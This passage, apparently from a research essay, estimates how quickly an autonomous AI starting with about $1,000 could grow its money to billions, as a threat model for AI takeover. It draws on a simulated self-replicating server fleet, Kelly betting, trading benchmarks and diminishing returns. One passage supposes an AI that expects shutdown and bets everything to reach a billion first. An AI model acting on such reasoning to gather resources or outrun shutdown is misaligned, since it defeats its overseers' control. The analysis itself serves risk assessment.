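In the second run, the original server started with about €1,000 and 90 days of prepaid rent. The researchers set the fleet's daily income at up to ten times its rent and increased it in proportion to the number of servers. About half of the payments never arrived because the simulated Bitcoin network couldn't handle the load, so the servers received roughly four to five times their rent. The fleet reached about 70 servers by day 60, then varied between about 40 and 80 until the run ended on day 510.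 Over the whole run, the fleet added 268 servers and lost 190.

The fleet levelled off because the researchers stopped its income when it reached 60 servers and restored it when the number fell to 40. Their workstation couldn't run many more. The plateau therefore doesn't show how large such a fleet could grow with real customers.

The early growth is also a poor guide to later growth, because every new server automatically received its share of income, as if it had found customers on its first day. The fleet went from one server to 70 in 60 days, which is about six doublings, and at that pace a million-fold increase would take 195 days. Dogariu and Pouwelse say the run shows that the fleet works under favourable income, and that how to get users to pay is a question for later work.

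At market prices, the fleet would lose money. Its storage costs €241 per terabyte each month, compared with €20 to €25 from commercial providers. A server holds 0.4 terabytes, so it would earn €8 to €10 a month and cost €98 to rent, which makes R about 0.09. Dogariu and Pouwelse hope that some users would pay much more to store files that other services might remove. For the fleet to break even, those users would have to pay about ten times the market price.

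Keeping money idle slows growth. Suppose an AI follows something like the reserve rule and keeps $3 in reserve for every $1 it spends per cycle. Only a quarter of its money is invested, so at R = 1.2 the total grows by 5% per cycle instead of 20%. With 30-day cycles, a million-fold increase takes 23 years instead of 6.2. At R = 4, the same increase takes two years instead of ten months.

After the first 200 days of the simulation, the less cautious servers funded new servers about 50% more often than the cautious ones while income was flowing, and they died slightly less often during the pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse think this is because the pauses were too short for a large reserve to matter.

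Separate wallets probably also contributed to the high turnover. About 160 of the 270 servers lasted less than 80 days, while a few that received more income early ran much longer and kept funding new ones. With a shared wallet, surplus income from some servers could have paid the rent of others. A shared reserve can also be smaller than the separate reserves combined, as long as the servers don't all lose their income at once.

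### Doing each job with less compute

Running more copies lets an AI do more work, but at best it leaves R unchanged. A more efficient model raises R. If the compute needed for each job falls to a sixth in a year and customers keep paying the same price, the AI's revenue per dollar of compute rises sixfold.

Suppose R starts at 1.2 and the AI has monthly cycles. A sixfold yearly improvement raises R by 16% a month, so it goes from 1.20 to 1.39, then 1.62, and reaches 7.2 after a year. If m is the monthly improvement factor (1.16 here), the stake after n cycles is

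starting stake × Rⁿ × m^(n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

where R is the starting value. The second factor makes growth faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. A million-fold increase takes about 13 months, compared with 76 months without any improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute per job | Months if R starts at 1.2 | Months if R starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 20 |
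| 3-fold | 16 | 12 |
| 6-fold | 13 | 11 |
| 16-fold | 11 | 9 |
| 36-fold | 10 | 8 |
| 60-fold | 9 | 8 |

Improvement helps most when margins are thin, and a few-fold improvement per year provides most of the benefit. At R = 1.2, raising the yearly improvement from sixfold to 60-fold saves only four months. An AI that starts at a loss, with R = 0.8, would still become profitable in its third month and multiply its money a million-fold in 16 months. It would do slightly better if it held its money for two months and started when R passed 1.

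Early results are misleading when growth speeds up like this. In the example that takes 13 months, $1,000 becomes only $2,700 after three months and $28,000 after six. If growth continued at the average rate of the first three months, the million-fold increase would take 42 months.

The calculation assumes that compute is the AI's only cost. If half of its initial spending goes on advertising and other things that don't get cheaper, R can't rise above 2.4, however efficient the model becomes. The million-fold increase then takes 23 months.

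### How fast efficiency is improving

The figure of about sixfold a year for the fall in compute needed to train a model of a given ability comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of ability. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra training compute raises ability, and attributed the rest of the progress to better methods. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold, mostly because the results differ so much between Llama generations.

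This measures training compute, but R depends on the cost of running the model. The two often fall together, since a smaller model can be cheaper to train and to run, but they can also move in opposite directions. Many recent gains in ability come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute per job. An estimate should therefore use the cost of a completed job where possible, and treat sixfold as a rough guide.

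Other estimates of training efficiency are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used far more compute than they needed. It is easy to improve on an inefficient model, so this range probably overstates progress at the frontier.

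In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better methods. He adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, efficiency has improved faster than Ho and colleagues' data suggest.

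Progress may also be speeding up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. At twice the pace, a sixfold yearly improvement becomes 36-fold, which would shorten the 13 months in the example to 10. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. An estimate of R based on today's agents would then be out of date before the AI had made its billions.

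### When rivals improve too

These times all assume that prices stay constant. If rivals' costs also fall sixfold a year and competition pushes prices down equally fast, R stays at 1.2 and the million-fold increase again takes 76 months. If prices fall half as fast, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, the increase takes 18 months.

If prices fall sixfold a year, an AI that doesn't improve soon starts losing money. It becomes unprofitable after about five weeks if it starts at R = 1.2, and after about 15 months even if it starts at R = 10. It may therefore need to spend some money on better models just to keep R from falling.

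Compute can also become more expensive. 中财网 reports that B200 rents rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, while the price of AI output fell. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, each job would need 36% less compute after three months, but with rents up 40%, the cost per job would fall by only 11%. R would fall if the price of the work dropped by more than that.

An AI's profits depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is, and for how long. Suppose it learns to do the same work as its rivals with a sixth of the compute. If they catch up at the pace MIRI estimates, they will match it in five to eight months. The AI could make large profits in the meantime, but we shouldn't assume that its advantage would last for all 20 doublings.

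### What research costs an AI with little money

An AI can adopt publicly available improvements at almost no cost, but so can its rivals. To gain an advantage, it has to find its own improvements, which is expensive at the frontier. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is about $1,200 a second, so an AI's initial $1,000 would cover less than a second of it.

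Training a single model costs much less. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or $190 million at October's rent of $2.74 an hour. An AI starting with $1,000 needs 17.5 doublings to afford that, and by then it has almost reached its target. If the cost of matching that model falls sixfold a year, it will drop to about $32 million after one year and $5 million after two.

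backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that such low figures bring dangerous models within reach of people whose compute nobody monitors. A reply points out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable ones may have used more. Either way, it excludes the cost of all the experiments that led to the final method.

Those experiments need compute as well as researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

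(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much research labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if the compute for experiments stays the same. If both increase tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. An AI has to pay for compute both to run the copies that do the research and to test their ideas, so a small AI can't make up for a lack of money by running more copies of itself as researchers.

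Small experiments can also fail to show a method's benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. At October's rental prices, 10²⁰ operations cost about $190 and 10²⁵ cost $19 million. An AI with $1,000 would see only the 10% gain and might reasonably abandon the technique.

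Research can cost less if the AI only needs to get better at one kind of work. It could improve its instructions, write tools that save repeated effort, or adapt a small model to the job. The AI pays most of the cost once and saves on every later job, so this research pays off sooner for an AI with more money.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and reduces the compute per job by 10%. An AI with $1 million spends a tenth of its stake, and its larger profits make up for that in one cycle. An AI with $200,000 spends half its stake and needs seven cycles to catch up with where it would otherwise have been. In general, a project that costs a share s of the stake and saves a share d of the cost of each job pays for itself after

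ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − d) cycles

provided the AI spends its whole stake on jobs in every cycle and reinvests all of its revenue. If rivals copy the improvement and prices fall before then, the AI would have grown faster by spending the money on ordinary jobs.

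## Allowing for losses and the risk of ruin

The estimates so far assume that the AI never has a bad cycle. Real returns vary, and a percentage loss more than cancels an equal percentage gain. If $1,000 grows by 50% in one cycle and shrinks by 50% in the next, it becomes $1,500 and then $750, a loss of a quarter of the money even though the average return is zero.

### Why the average return overstates growth

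For a given average return, larger swings mean slower growth. A common approximation is

typical growth per cycle ≈ average return − ½ × variance

"Typical" means the median here, so half of all AIs in the same position would do better and half worse. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the returns from their average. In the example, each return is 0.5 away from the average of zero, so the variance is 0.25 and the formula gives a loss of 12.5% per cycle. The true figure is 13.4%. The formula is more accurate for smaller returns.

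Suppose an AI's R is 1.6 in half of its cycles and 0.8 in the other half. R averages 1.2, but the AI typically needs 112 cycles for a million-fold increase, compared with 76 if R were always 1.2. With 30-day cycles, that is 9.2 years instead of 6.2. If R is instead 2.2 or 0.2 equally often, the average is still 1.2, but a typical stake loses about a third of its value per cycle.

Doing many small jobs reduces the swings in earnings, because good and bad results partly cancel out. If jobs succeed or fail independently, doing ten times as many in a cycle cuts the variance of the return to a tenth. But an AI with $1,000 can't afford many jobs. Suppose each attempt costs $150, a success pays $600, and clients accept 30% of attempts, which makes R 1.2. The AI can pay for six attempts, and there is a 12% chance that all six fail. Even if it takes jobs one at a time and keeps all its profit, it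 has a 46% chance of eventually running out of money. If it starts with $5,000, the chance is only 1.4%.

### How much to risk at once

John Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) shows how much a gambler with an advantage should bet each time. The answer, now known as the *Kelly criterion*, applies to any series of risky investments in which the investor can reinvest the winnings and choose how much to risk.

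Suppose the AI makes a series of bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. A win doubles the money it bets, and a loss takes all of it. If the AI bets everything each time, 20 wins in a row turn $1,000 into just over $1 billion. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 bets is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Each dollar bet returns $1.20 on average, so the average result after 20 bets is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times the starting money, but that average comes entirely from the rare case in which the AI wins every bet.

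Now suppose the AI bets a share k of its money each time. The logarithm of its money grows per bet by an average of

0.6 × ln(1 + k) + 0.4 × ln(1 − k)

which is highest when k is 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the best share is 2p − 1.

| Share bet each time | Average return per bet | Typical growth per bet | Bets for a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 918 |
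| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 686 |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% | 937 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | never |
| 100% | 20% | total loss | never |

The average return keeps rising as the bets get larger, but typical growth peaks when each bet is 20% of capital and turns negative above about 39%. Holding money in reserve can therefore speed up growth when returns are risky, although it slowed growth in the earlier examples, where R was certain.

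For bets that aren't even-money, the best share is p − (1 − p) ÷ w, where w is the profit per dollar bet if the bet wins. The $150 job that pays $600 has a w of 3 and a p of 0.3, so the AI should risk 6.7% of its money on it. That makes $150 the right amount for an AI with $2,250. An AI with $1,000 risks 15%, more than twice the best share, which is why it so often runs out of money.

The formula also requires knowing the odds. If the AI believes it wins 60% of the time but really wins 55%, betting 20% of its money gives it no growth. Many investors therefore use *half Kelly*, betting half the amount the formula gives. If the 60% estimate is right, this keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. If the true figure is 55%, half Kelly still grows the money by 0.5% per bet.

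Language models have managed this risk badly in at least one test. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English football season, five times each. Every model lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs lost everything. Nearly all the models discussed the Kelly criterion, but many then bet round numbers or fixed amounts. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly formula, never used it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

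Better bet sizes wouldn't have made these models profitable, though, because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers'. A bettor with no advantage should bet nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4 reached this conclusion and cut its bets to pennies. Newer models may predict better.

### Samuelson's objection

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that maximising growth is only one possible aim. Someone who hates losses should bet less than Kelly's formula recommends, and someone who cares mainly about becoming very rich may want to bet more. Playing for longer doesn't change this. Kelly had accepted part of the point in his original paper, acknowledging that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best choice depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

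Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, agrees that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory but still finds the Kelly method very useful. He describes a simulation in which gamblers start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each returning an average of $1.14 per dollar bet. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs.

| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
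|---|---|---|
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |
| Median result | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Average result | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

A Kelly gambler can lose 98% of the money even after making 700 favourable bets. The average result also overstates how fast the money typically grows. A million-fold increase would take about 2,500 bets at the pace of the average Kelly result, but 3,400 at the pace of the median.

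Kelly's rule suits an AI with a distant target and no deadline, because it minimises the time needed to reach large goals. A deadline can make betting everything the better choice. Suppose an AI expects its developers to shut it down after 20 of the even-money bets, and only a billion dollars would be of any use to it. Betting 20% each time can't reach a billion, since even 20 wins in a row would multiply its money only 38-fold. Betting everything each time gives it a 1 in 27,000 chance. An estimate of how long growth typically takes can therefore miss the small chance that an AI willing to lose everything will grow its money much faster.

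### Losing everything at once

Some losses don't depend on how carefully the AI bets. A bank may freeze its account, a venture that holds most of its money may fail, or someone may shut the AI down. The simplest way to include such events is to assume a fixed risk h of total loss per doubling, which makes the chance of surviving n doublings (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Risk of total loss per doubling | Chance of surviving 10 doublings | Chance of surviving 20 doublings |
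|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

Averages almost completely hide the risk of ruin. If each AI has a 5% chance of losing everything in each doubling period, the average stake still grows 1.9-fold per period instead of twofold, and after 20 periods the average gain is about 376,000-fold. By then, however, 64% of the AIs have nothing, and the rest have multiplied their money about a million-fold, as fast as they would have without the risk. Reporting the time and the chance of success separately is therefore clearer than combining them in a slower growth rate.

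If the risk of ruin depends on time, faster growth makes survival more likely. If that risk is 5% every 30 days and each cycle takes 30 days, an AI with R = 1.2 has a 2% chance of lasting until its money has grown a million-fold. The chance is 36% at R = 2 and 60% at R = 4.

The risk of ruin probably changes as the AI grows. A small AI can fail because it can't pay its bills, while a large one attracts more attention from banks and governments. If the risk is 10% for each of the first ten doublings and 2% for each of the next ten, the chance of surviving all twenty is 0.35 × 0.82, or about 28%. We can't get the right numbers from the business trials, because none of the agents with real money doubled it even once. An estimate should therefore show the result for several levels of risk.

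### One agent or many

If many agents try, it can be likely that at least one makes billions even though each one will probably fail. For example, if 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

Copies of one model are far from independent, because they have the same skills and blind spots, tend to produce the same ideas, and may all depend on a provider that can cut them off together. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,505 cryptocurrency trading accounts, all run by the same Qwen model. Each user set their own agent's strategy, but 1,544 of the agents bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026. Different models can also lose money together. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) reports that agents running on 21 different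 models all lost money on 10 October 2025, when most of the stocks available to them fell sharply.

Suppose 1,000 copies all pursue the same business idea, and there is only a 10% chance that the idea can work. If it can, each copy has a 10% chance of making it work. Each copy still has a 1% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, instead of the nearly 100% it would be if the copies succeeded or failed independently. The average number of successes is 10 in both cases, but with the shared idea there are either about 100 successes or none.

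Success stories are also misleading when there are many attempts. If 1,000 agents with no skill each start with $1,000 and go double or nothing on ten fair coin flips in a row, there is a 62% chance that at least one ends up with more than $1 million. Someone writing about that agent might credit its strategy. Journalists likewise picked Medvi, the fast-growing drug seller, out of many new companies, most of which nobody profiles. A fair assessment would compare such a success with the results of everyone who tried something similar.

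*Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes one such winner. The Fin-Analyst agent gained 13.5% trading Tesla shares over about seven weeks in a live contest, while holding them would have lost 14.7%. It finished first among the agents entered. The result may reflect skill, but the best entry in any contest has usually been lucky too. An agent that stayed out of the market would also have beaten the shares by 14.7 percentage points.

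### Tests in live markets

Trading seems well suited to an AI with a little money because it needs no customers and lets the AI reinvest its earnings within minutes, although large trades move prices against the trader. Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade at live prices.

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the research lab Nof1. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade six cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models saw prices and other numerical data but no news, and made a decision every two to three minutes. They could also use *leverage*, taking positions larger than their own money could buy.

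According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59%, with GPT-5 last at $4,126. Together, the six lost 30% of their money.

A little over two days into the season, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23%, a pace that would multiply money a million-fold in about five months. But its positions were worth more than seven times its account, so a fall of about 13% in the coins' prices would have wiped out the account. It finished the season with $5,799. Nof1 cautions that early successes may be luck and that a single short season can't establish which model trades best.

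The next table compares Alpha Arena with two other tests. Yu and colleagues gave their 21 models simulated money to invest in American stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. In DX Terminal Pro, the test with the 3,505 Qwen accounts, users funded the accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency, and the agents traded *memecoins*, tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity.

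| Test | Length | Money | Agents that made a profit | Median return | Return without trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | real | 2 of 6 | −44% | 0% (cash) |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 50 trading days | simulated | 21 of 21 | +3.6% | about +5% (S&P 500) |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 50 trading days | simulated | 4 of 21 | −22% | 0% (cash) |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | real | 16% of 3,505 | −51% | 0% (ether) |

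The models did best on stocks, but almost anyone who owned American stocks in those weeks made money, and most of the models earned less than the S&P 500 index. Success in one market didn't carry over to the other. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks, at 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

Fees probably explain much of the loss in DX Terminal Pro. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling back with the whole account 15 times would halve the money even if prices never moved. Together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, but the median account kept only 49%. The gap may be because larger accounts did better, or because a few big winners made up for many losers.

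In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested models with simulated $10,000 accounts for seven weeks, ending in January 2026. GPT-5 lost 1.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results to models following the consensus and failing to connect events, but seven weeks is too short to distinguish poor reasoning from bad luck.

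Luck alone can make a large difference to an agent's results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs that replayed three periods of the US stock market. Two runs of the same model, differing only in the randomness of its answers, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period was only 8.7 points. None of the runs showed a statistically significant profit beyond what exposure to the market and common investment styles explained.

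*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund, though it also had a larger fall along the way. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' analysis, so the result is weak evidence about the models' judgement.

Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, which traded with leverage between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. These agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. Under the Kelly criterion, riskier bets should be smaller, but the agents' median leverage was fivefold in both calm and volatile markets. The exchange forcibly closed 3% of their positions after heavy losses, and these positions accounted for 74% of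 the money lost on losing trades.

Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations with three models, including the newer Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Fable 5 cost $204 to run, compared with $8 for one of the Qwen models. For an AI with $1,000, the $196 difference is about a fifth of its money.

Even at the winners' rates of return, growth would be slow by the standards of a takeover scenario. If Qwen3 Max could repeat its 22% gain every 17 days without a setback, a million-fold increase would take 3.2 years. It would take about 14 years at DeepSeek-V3's pace in the seven-week test, and about 22 years at the pace of Jia and colleagues' account.

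## Allowing for returns that fall as the sum grows

A method that works with $10,000 rarely works equally well with $100 million, but such times also assume that it does. An AI with $1,000 can pick the best few jobs on a marketplace, but by the time it has $100 million it has already taken those, so it has to accept worse jobs, cut its prices or find new customers.

### A formula for falling returns

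A simple model of falling returns makes profit proportional to the stake raised to a power, *a*. If *a* is 1, ten times the money earns ten times the profit, as in the earlier calculations. If *a* is 0.8, ten times the money earns only 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times the profit. If *a* is 0, extra money earns nothing, as when an agent's only vending machine is already full.

Let x be the stake as a multiple of the starting sum, and r the rate of return at the start. If the AI reinvests its profit continuously, the stake grows at the rate

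dx/dt = r × x^a

Dividing both sides by x^a and integrating from 1 to the target multiple X gives

time = (X^(1 − a) − 1) ÷ (r × (1 − a))

When a is exactly 1, this becomes zero divided by zero, and the time is ln X ÷ r instead.

Suppose an AI starts with $1,000 and at first earns 100% a month, so r is 1. If a is 0.8, then 1,000,000^0.2 is 15.85, and the million-fold increase to $1 billion takes (15.85 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or about 74 months.

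| Exponent | Monthly return at $1 million | Monthly return at $1 billion | Time to $1 million | Time to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 6.9 months | 13.8 months |
| 0.9 | 50% | 25% | 10 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 25% | 6.3% | 15 months | 74 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 5 years | 167 years |

At a return of 100% a month, continuous reinvestment more than doubles the sum each month, because each day's profit starts earning at once. If the AI reinvested only at the end of each month, the time in the first row would rise from 13.8 months to 20. The time in the 0.8 row would change much less, from 74 months to about 80.

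The exponent, a, matters because its effect builds up over 20 doublings. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before, which is 7% longer when a is 0.9, 15% longer at 0.8 and 41% longer at 0.5. At 0.8, the first doubling takes 23 days and the last takes ten months. Doubling the starting return only halves the total time. To reach $1 billion in 13.8 months with an exponent of 0.8, the AI would have to start at 537% a month.

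Early results say almost nothing about the exponent. The first doubling takes 21 days if a is 1 and 25 days if a is 0.5, so someone watching an AI turn $1,000 into $2,000 could hardly tell whether it needed 14 months or 167 years. Measuring the exponent takes results from two very different stakes:

a = ln(ratio of profits) ÷ ln(ratio of stakes)

If an AI makes $1,000 a month on $1,000 and $50,000 a month on $100,000, the exponent a is ln 50 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.85. If the AI became more capable between the two measurements, the true exponent is lower, because some of the extra profit came from that improvement and not from the larger sum.

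The exponent is easy to apply to revenue by mistake, which gives very different results. Suppose R starts at 2 and revenue grows as spending to the power of 0.9. R then falls by 7% each time the stake doubles and reaches 1 when the stake is 2¹⁰ times its starting size, so the AI can never profitably spend more than about $1 million per cycle. If R starts at 4, it reaches 1 at $1.05 billion. An AI that spends its whole stake every time then needs 54 cycles for the million-fold increase, compared with 10 if R stayed at 4. It could finish in about 40 by spending no more than $366 million per cycle, because each extra dollar beyond that brings in less than a dollar. If R starts at 10, the increase takes nine cycles instead of six. A high starting margin therefore protects an AI against falling prices for much longer than a thin one.

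### Falling demand for freelance work

AI has already changed demand for freelance work, though its effect on prices is harder to see. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients post on Upwork. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of recent job posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Clients can now use ChatGPT instead of hiring a writer, which leaves an AI seller with fewer jobs of the kind it does best.

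Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the category most exposed to AI, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last year of the data the gap was 9.6%. Clients in exposed categories also gave less weight to education, experience and reviews, and shifted towards cheaper workers. That shift is clear only in the last year, when higher-priced workers' advantage in demand shrank by 7.9%.

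Reputation now counts for less, which helps an AI with no track record. But an AI that wins work by being cheap has to stay cheaper than other sellers using similar models. There are also more sellers than before. Upwork (2026) reports that the share of skilled American knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year.

Neither study shows that rates have fallen generally. Siddiq and Zhang saw each worker's hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so they could measure whom clients hired but not how rates changed. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were 52% higher for AI-related posts than for comparable posts, while hourly rates were 1.5% higher. The budgets seem to be larger mostly because the projects are larger.

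Average pay can also stay steady while the easiest work loses its value, because the average leaves out work that clients have stopped buying. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell 21%, relative to manual-intensive work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more.

Interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) give more direct evidence on prices. One freelancer described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. He said people now do it for $1 to $3, and blamed first inexperienced newcomers and then AI and template websites. Another said a client negotiated a lower price just by saying that AI could do the job.

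Suppose an AI spends $1 to produce and sell a logo, including failed attempts. At a price of $5, R is 5 and a million-fold increase takes nine cycles. At a price of $2, it takes 20 cycles, and at $1 the AI makes no profit.

These price changes come from everyone's use of AI, whereas the exponent describes how one AI's growth affects its own returns. A seller with $1,000 has almost no effect on Upwork's prices, so its exponent is probably close to 1 at first. The exponent should fall once the AI does a noticeable share of the work in a category, which could happen early in a category as small as content writing.

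### The Medallion fund

In trading, returns fall with size because large orders move prices. Someone buying $1,000 of a company's shares pays the current price, but someone buying $100 million pushes the price up before the order is complete. Other traders may also find the same opportunity and use it up.

The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, checked the before-fee figure against the fund's yearly size and profit. They found a simple average of 66.0% a year and a compounded return of 63.2% a year.

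| Measure of Medallion's growth | Rate a year | Million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average return before fees | 66.1% | 27 years |
| The same returns, compounded | 63.2% | 28 years |
| Average return after fees | 39.1% | 42 years |
| Growth of the original money plus all profits | 31.8% | 50 years |

Even the highest rate is far too slow for most takeover scenarios, and nobody could have earned it on a growing fortune. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that Renaissance caps the fund at $9 billion to $10 billion and pays out the profits every six months, because Simons decided early on that too much money destroys returns. The yearly figures agree, with the fund at $9.5 billion or $10 billion throughout 2010–2018. (Rekenthaler (2017), in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*, gives a size of only $3.5 billion, which would imply a return of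 over 240% in 2017.)

Ignoring the cap leads to absurd results. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in the Medallion Fund in 1988 would have grown to almost $400 million by the end of 2018 (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). Using the same method, Guo and Liu calculate that the fund's original $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion, more than the value of the US stock market. The fund's actual profits over those 31 years were a little over $100 billion.

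Guo and Liu count those profits in their own estimate, the 31.8% in the table, but assume that the profits earned nothing after leaving the fund, so the estimate somewhat understates how fast the owners' money grew. By the same method, growth slowed from 51.8% a year in 1988–2001 to 19.1% in 2002–2018, when the fund's size was mostly fixed.

Medallion's percentage returns didn't fall as it grew. They averaged 53% in the first 14 years, when the fund never started a year with more than $3.8 billion, and 72% in 2010–2018. Better methods probably made up for the larger size, and the cap kept out money that would have earned less. An exponent estimated from the fund's returns alone would therefore be 1 or more.

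Renaissance's other funds give a better idea of what happens beyond the cap. Whyte reports that two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, when Medallion gained 76%. Bloomberg put the firm's funds for outside investors at about $26 billion in 2016. If those funds were the same size in 2018 and all gained 8.5%, Renaissance as a whole made about $9.8 billion on $36 billion, while Medallion alone made $7.6 billion on $10 billion. That gives an exponent of about 0.2 for money above the cap, though the figure is rough because the other funds use different strategies and may have grown after 2016.

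An AI that somehow matched Medallion's returns would reach $1 billion well before the cap limited its growth. The main obstacle would be earning those returns, which also depend on borrowing. Bloomberg reports that the group behind most of the fund's profits uses leverage of four to five times its capital. An AI that couldn't borrow would earn much less from the same trades. Someone trading a few thousand dollars may be able to earn higher returns than Medallion's, but probably in markets too small to absorb a billion.

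Other successful funds limit their size too. Fortune (2023) reported that the hedge fund firm Citadel planned to return about $7 billion to clients after its assets reached $63 billion. Earlier research disagreed about whether size hurts hedge funds' returns. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2024), in *Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence*, found that it mainly hurts funds that have already shown skill, which makes sense because a fund with no advantage has none to lose. The effect has weakened over time, which they think is because the industry has grown and used up many of the opportunities. The average fund's return beyond what market exposure explains fell from 0.46% a month in 1994–2002 to about zero in 2003–2020. If many other AIs traded on the same ideas, an AI's trading returns could fall in the same way while its own stake was still small.

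### Checking against the supply of chips

A fast growth estimate also has to fit the number of chips that exist. If an AI's money doubles every day, it has to spend $500 million on the last day to finish with $1 billion. Renting a chip at $5 an hour costs $120 a day, so the AI would need about 4.2 million chips. Spending $1 billion over a month would take about 274,000. Both numbers rise if rental prices fall. At the October price of an H100, doubling every day would take 7.6 million chips.

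Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew that fast during 2026, the total is now about 42 million.

| Spending at $5 an hour | Chips needed | Share of the end-2025 stock | Share of about 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|
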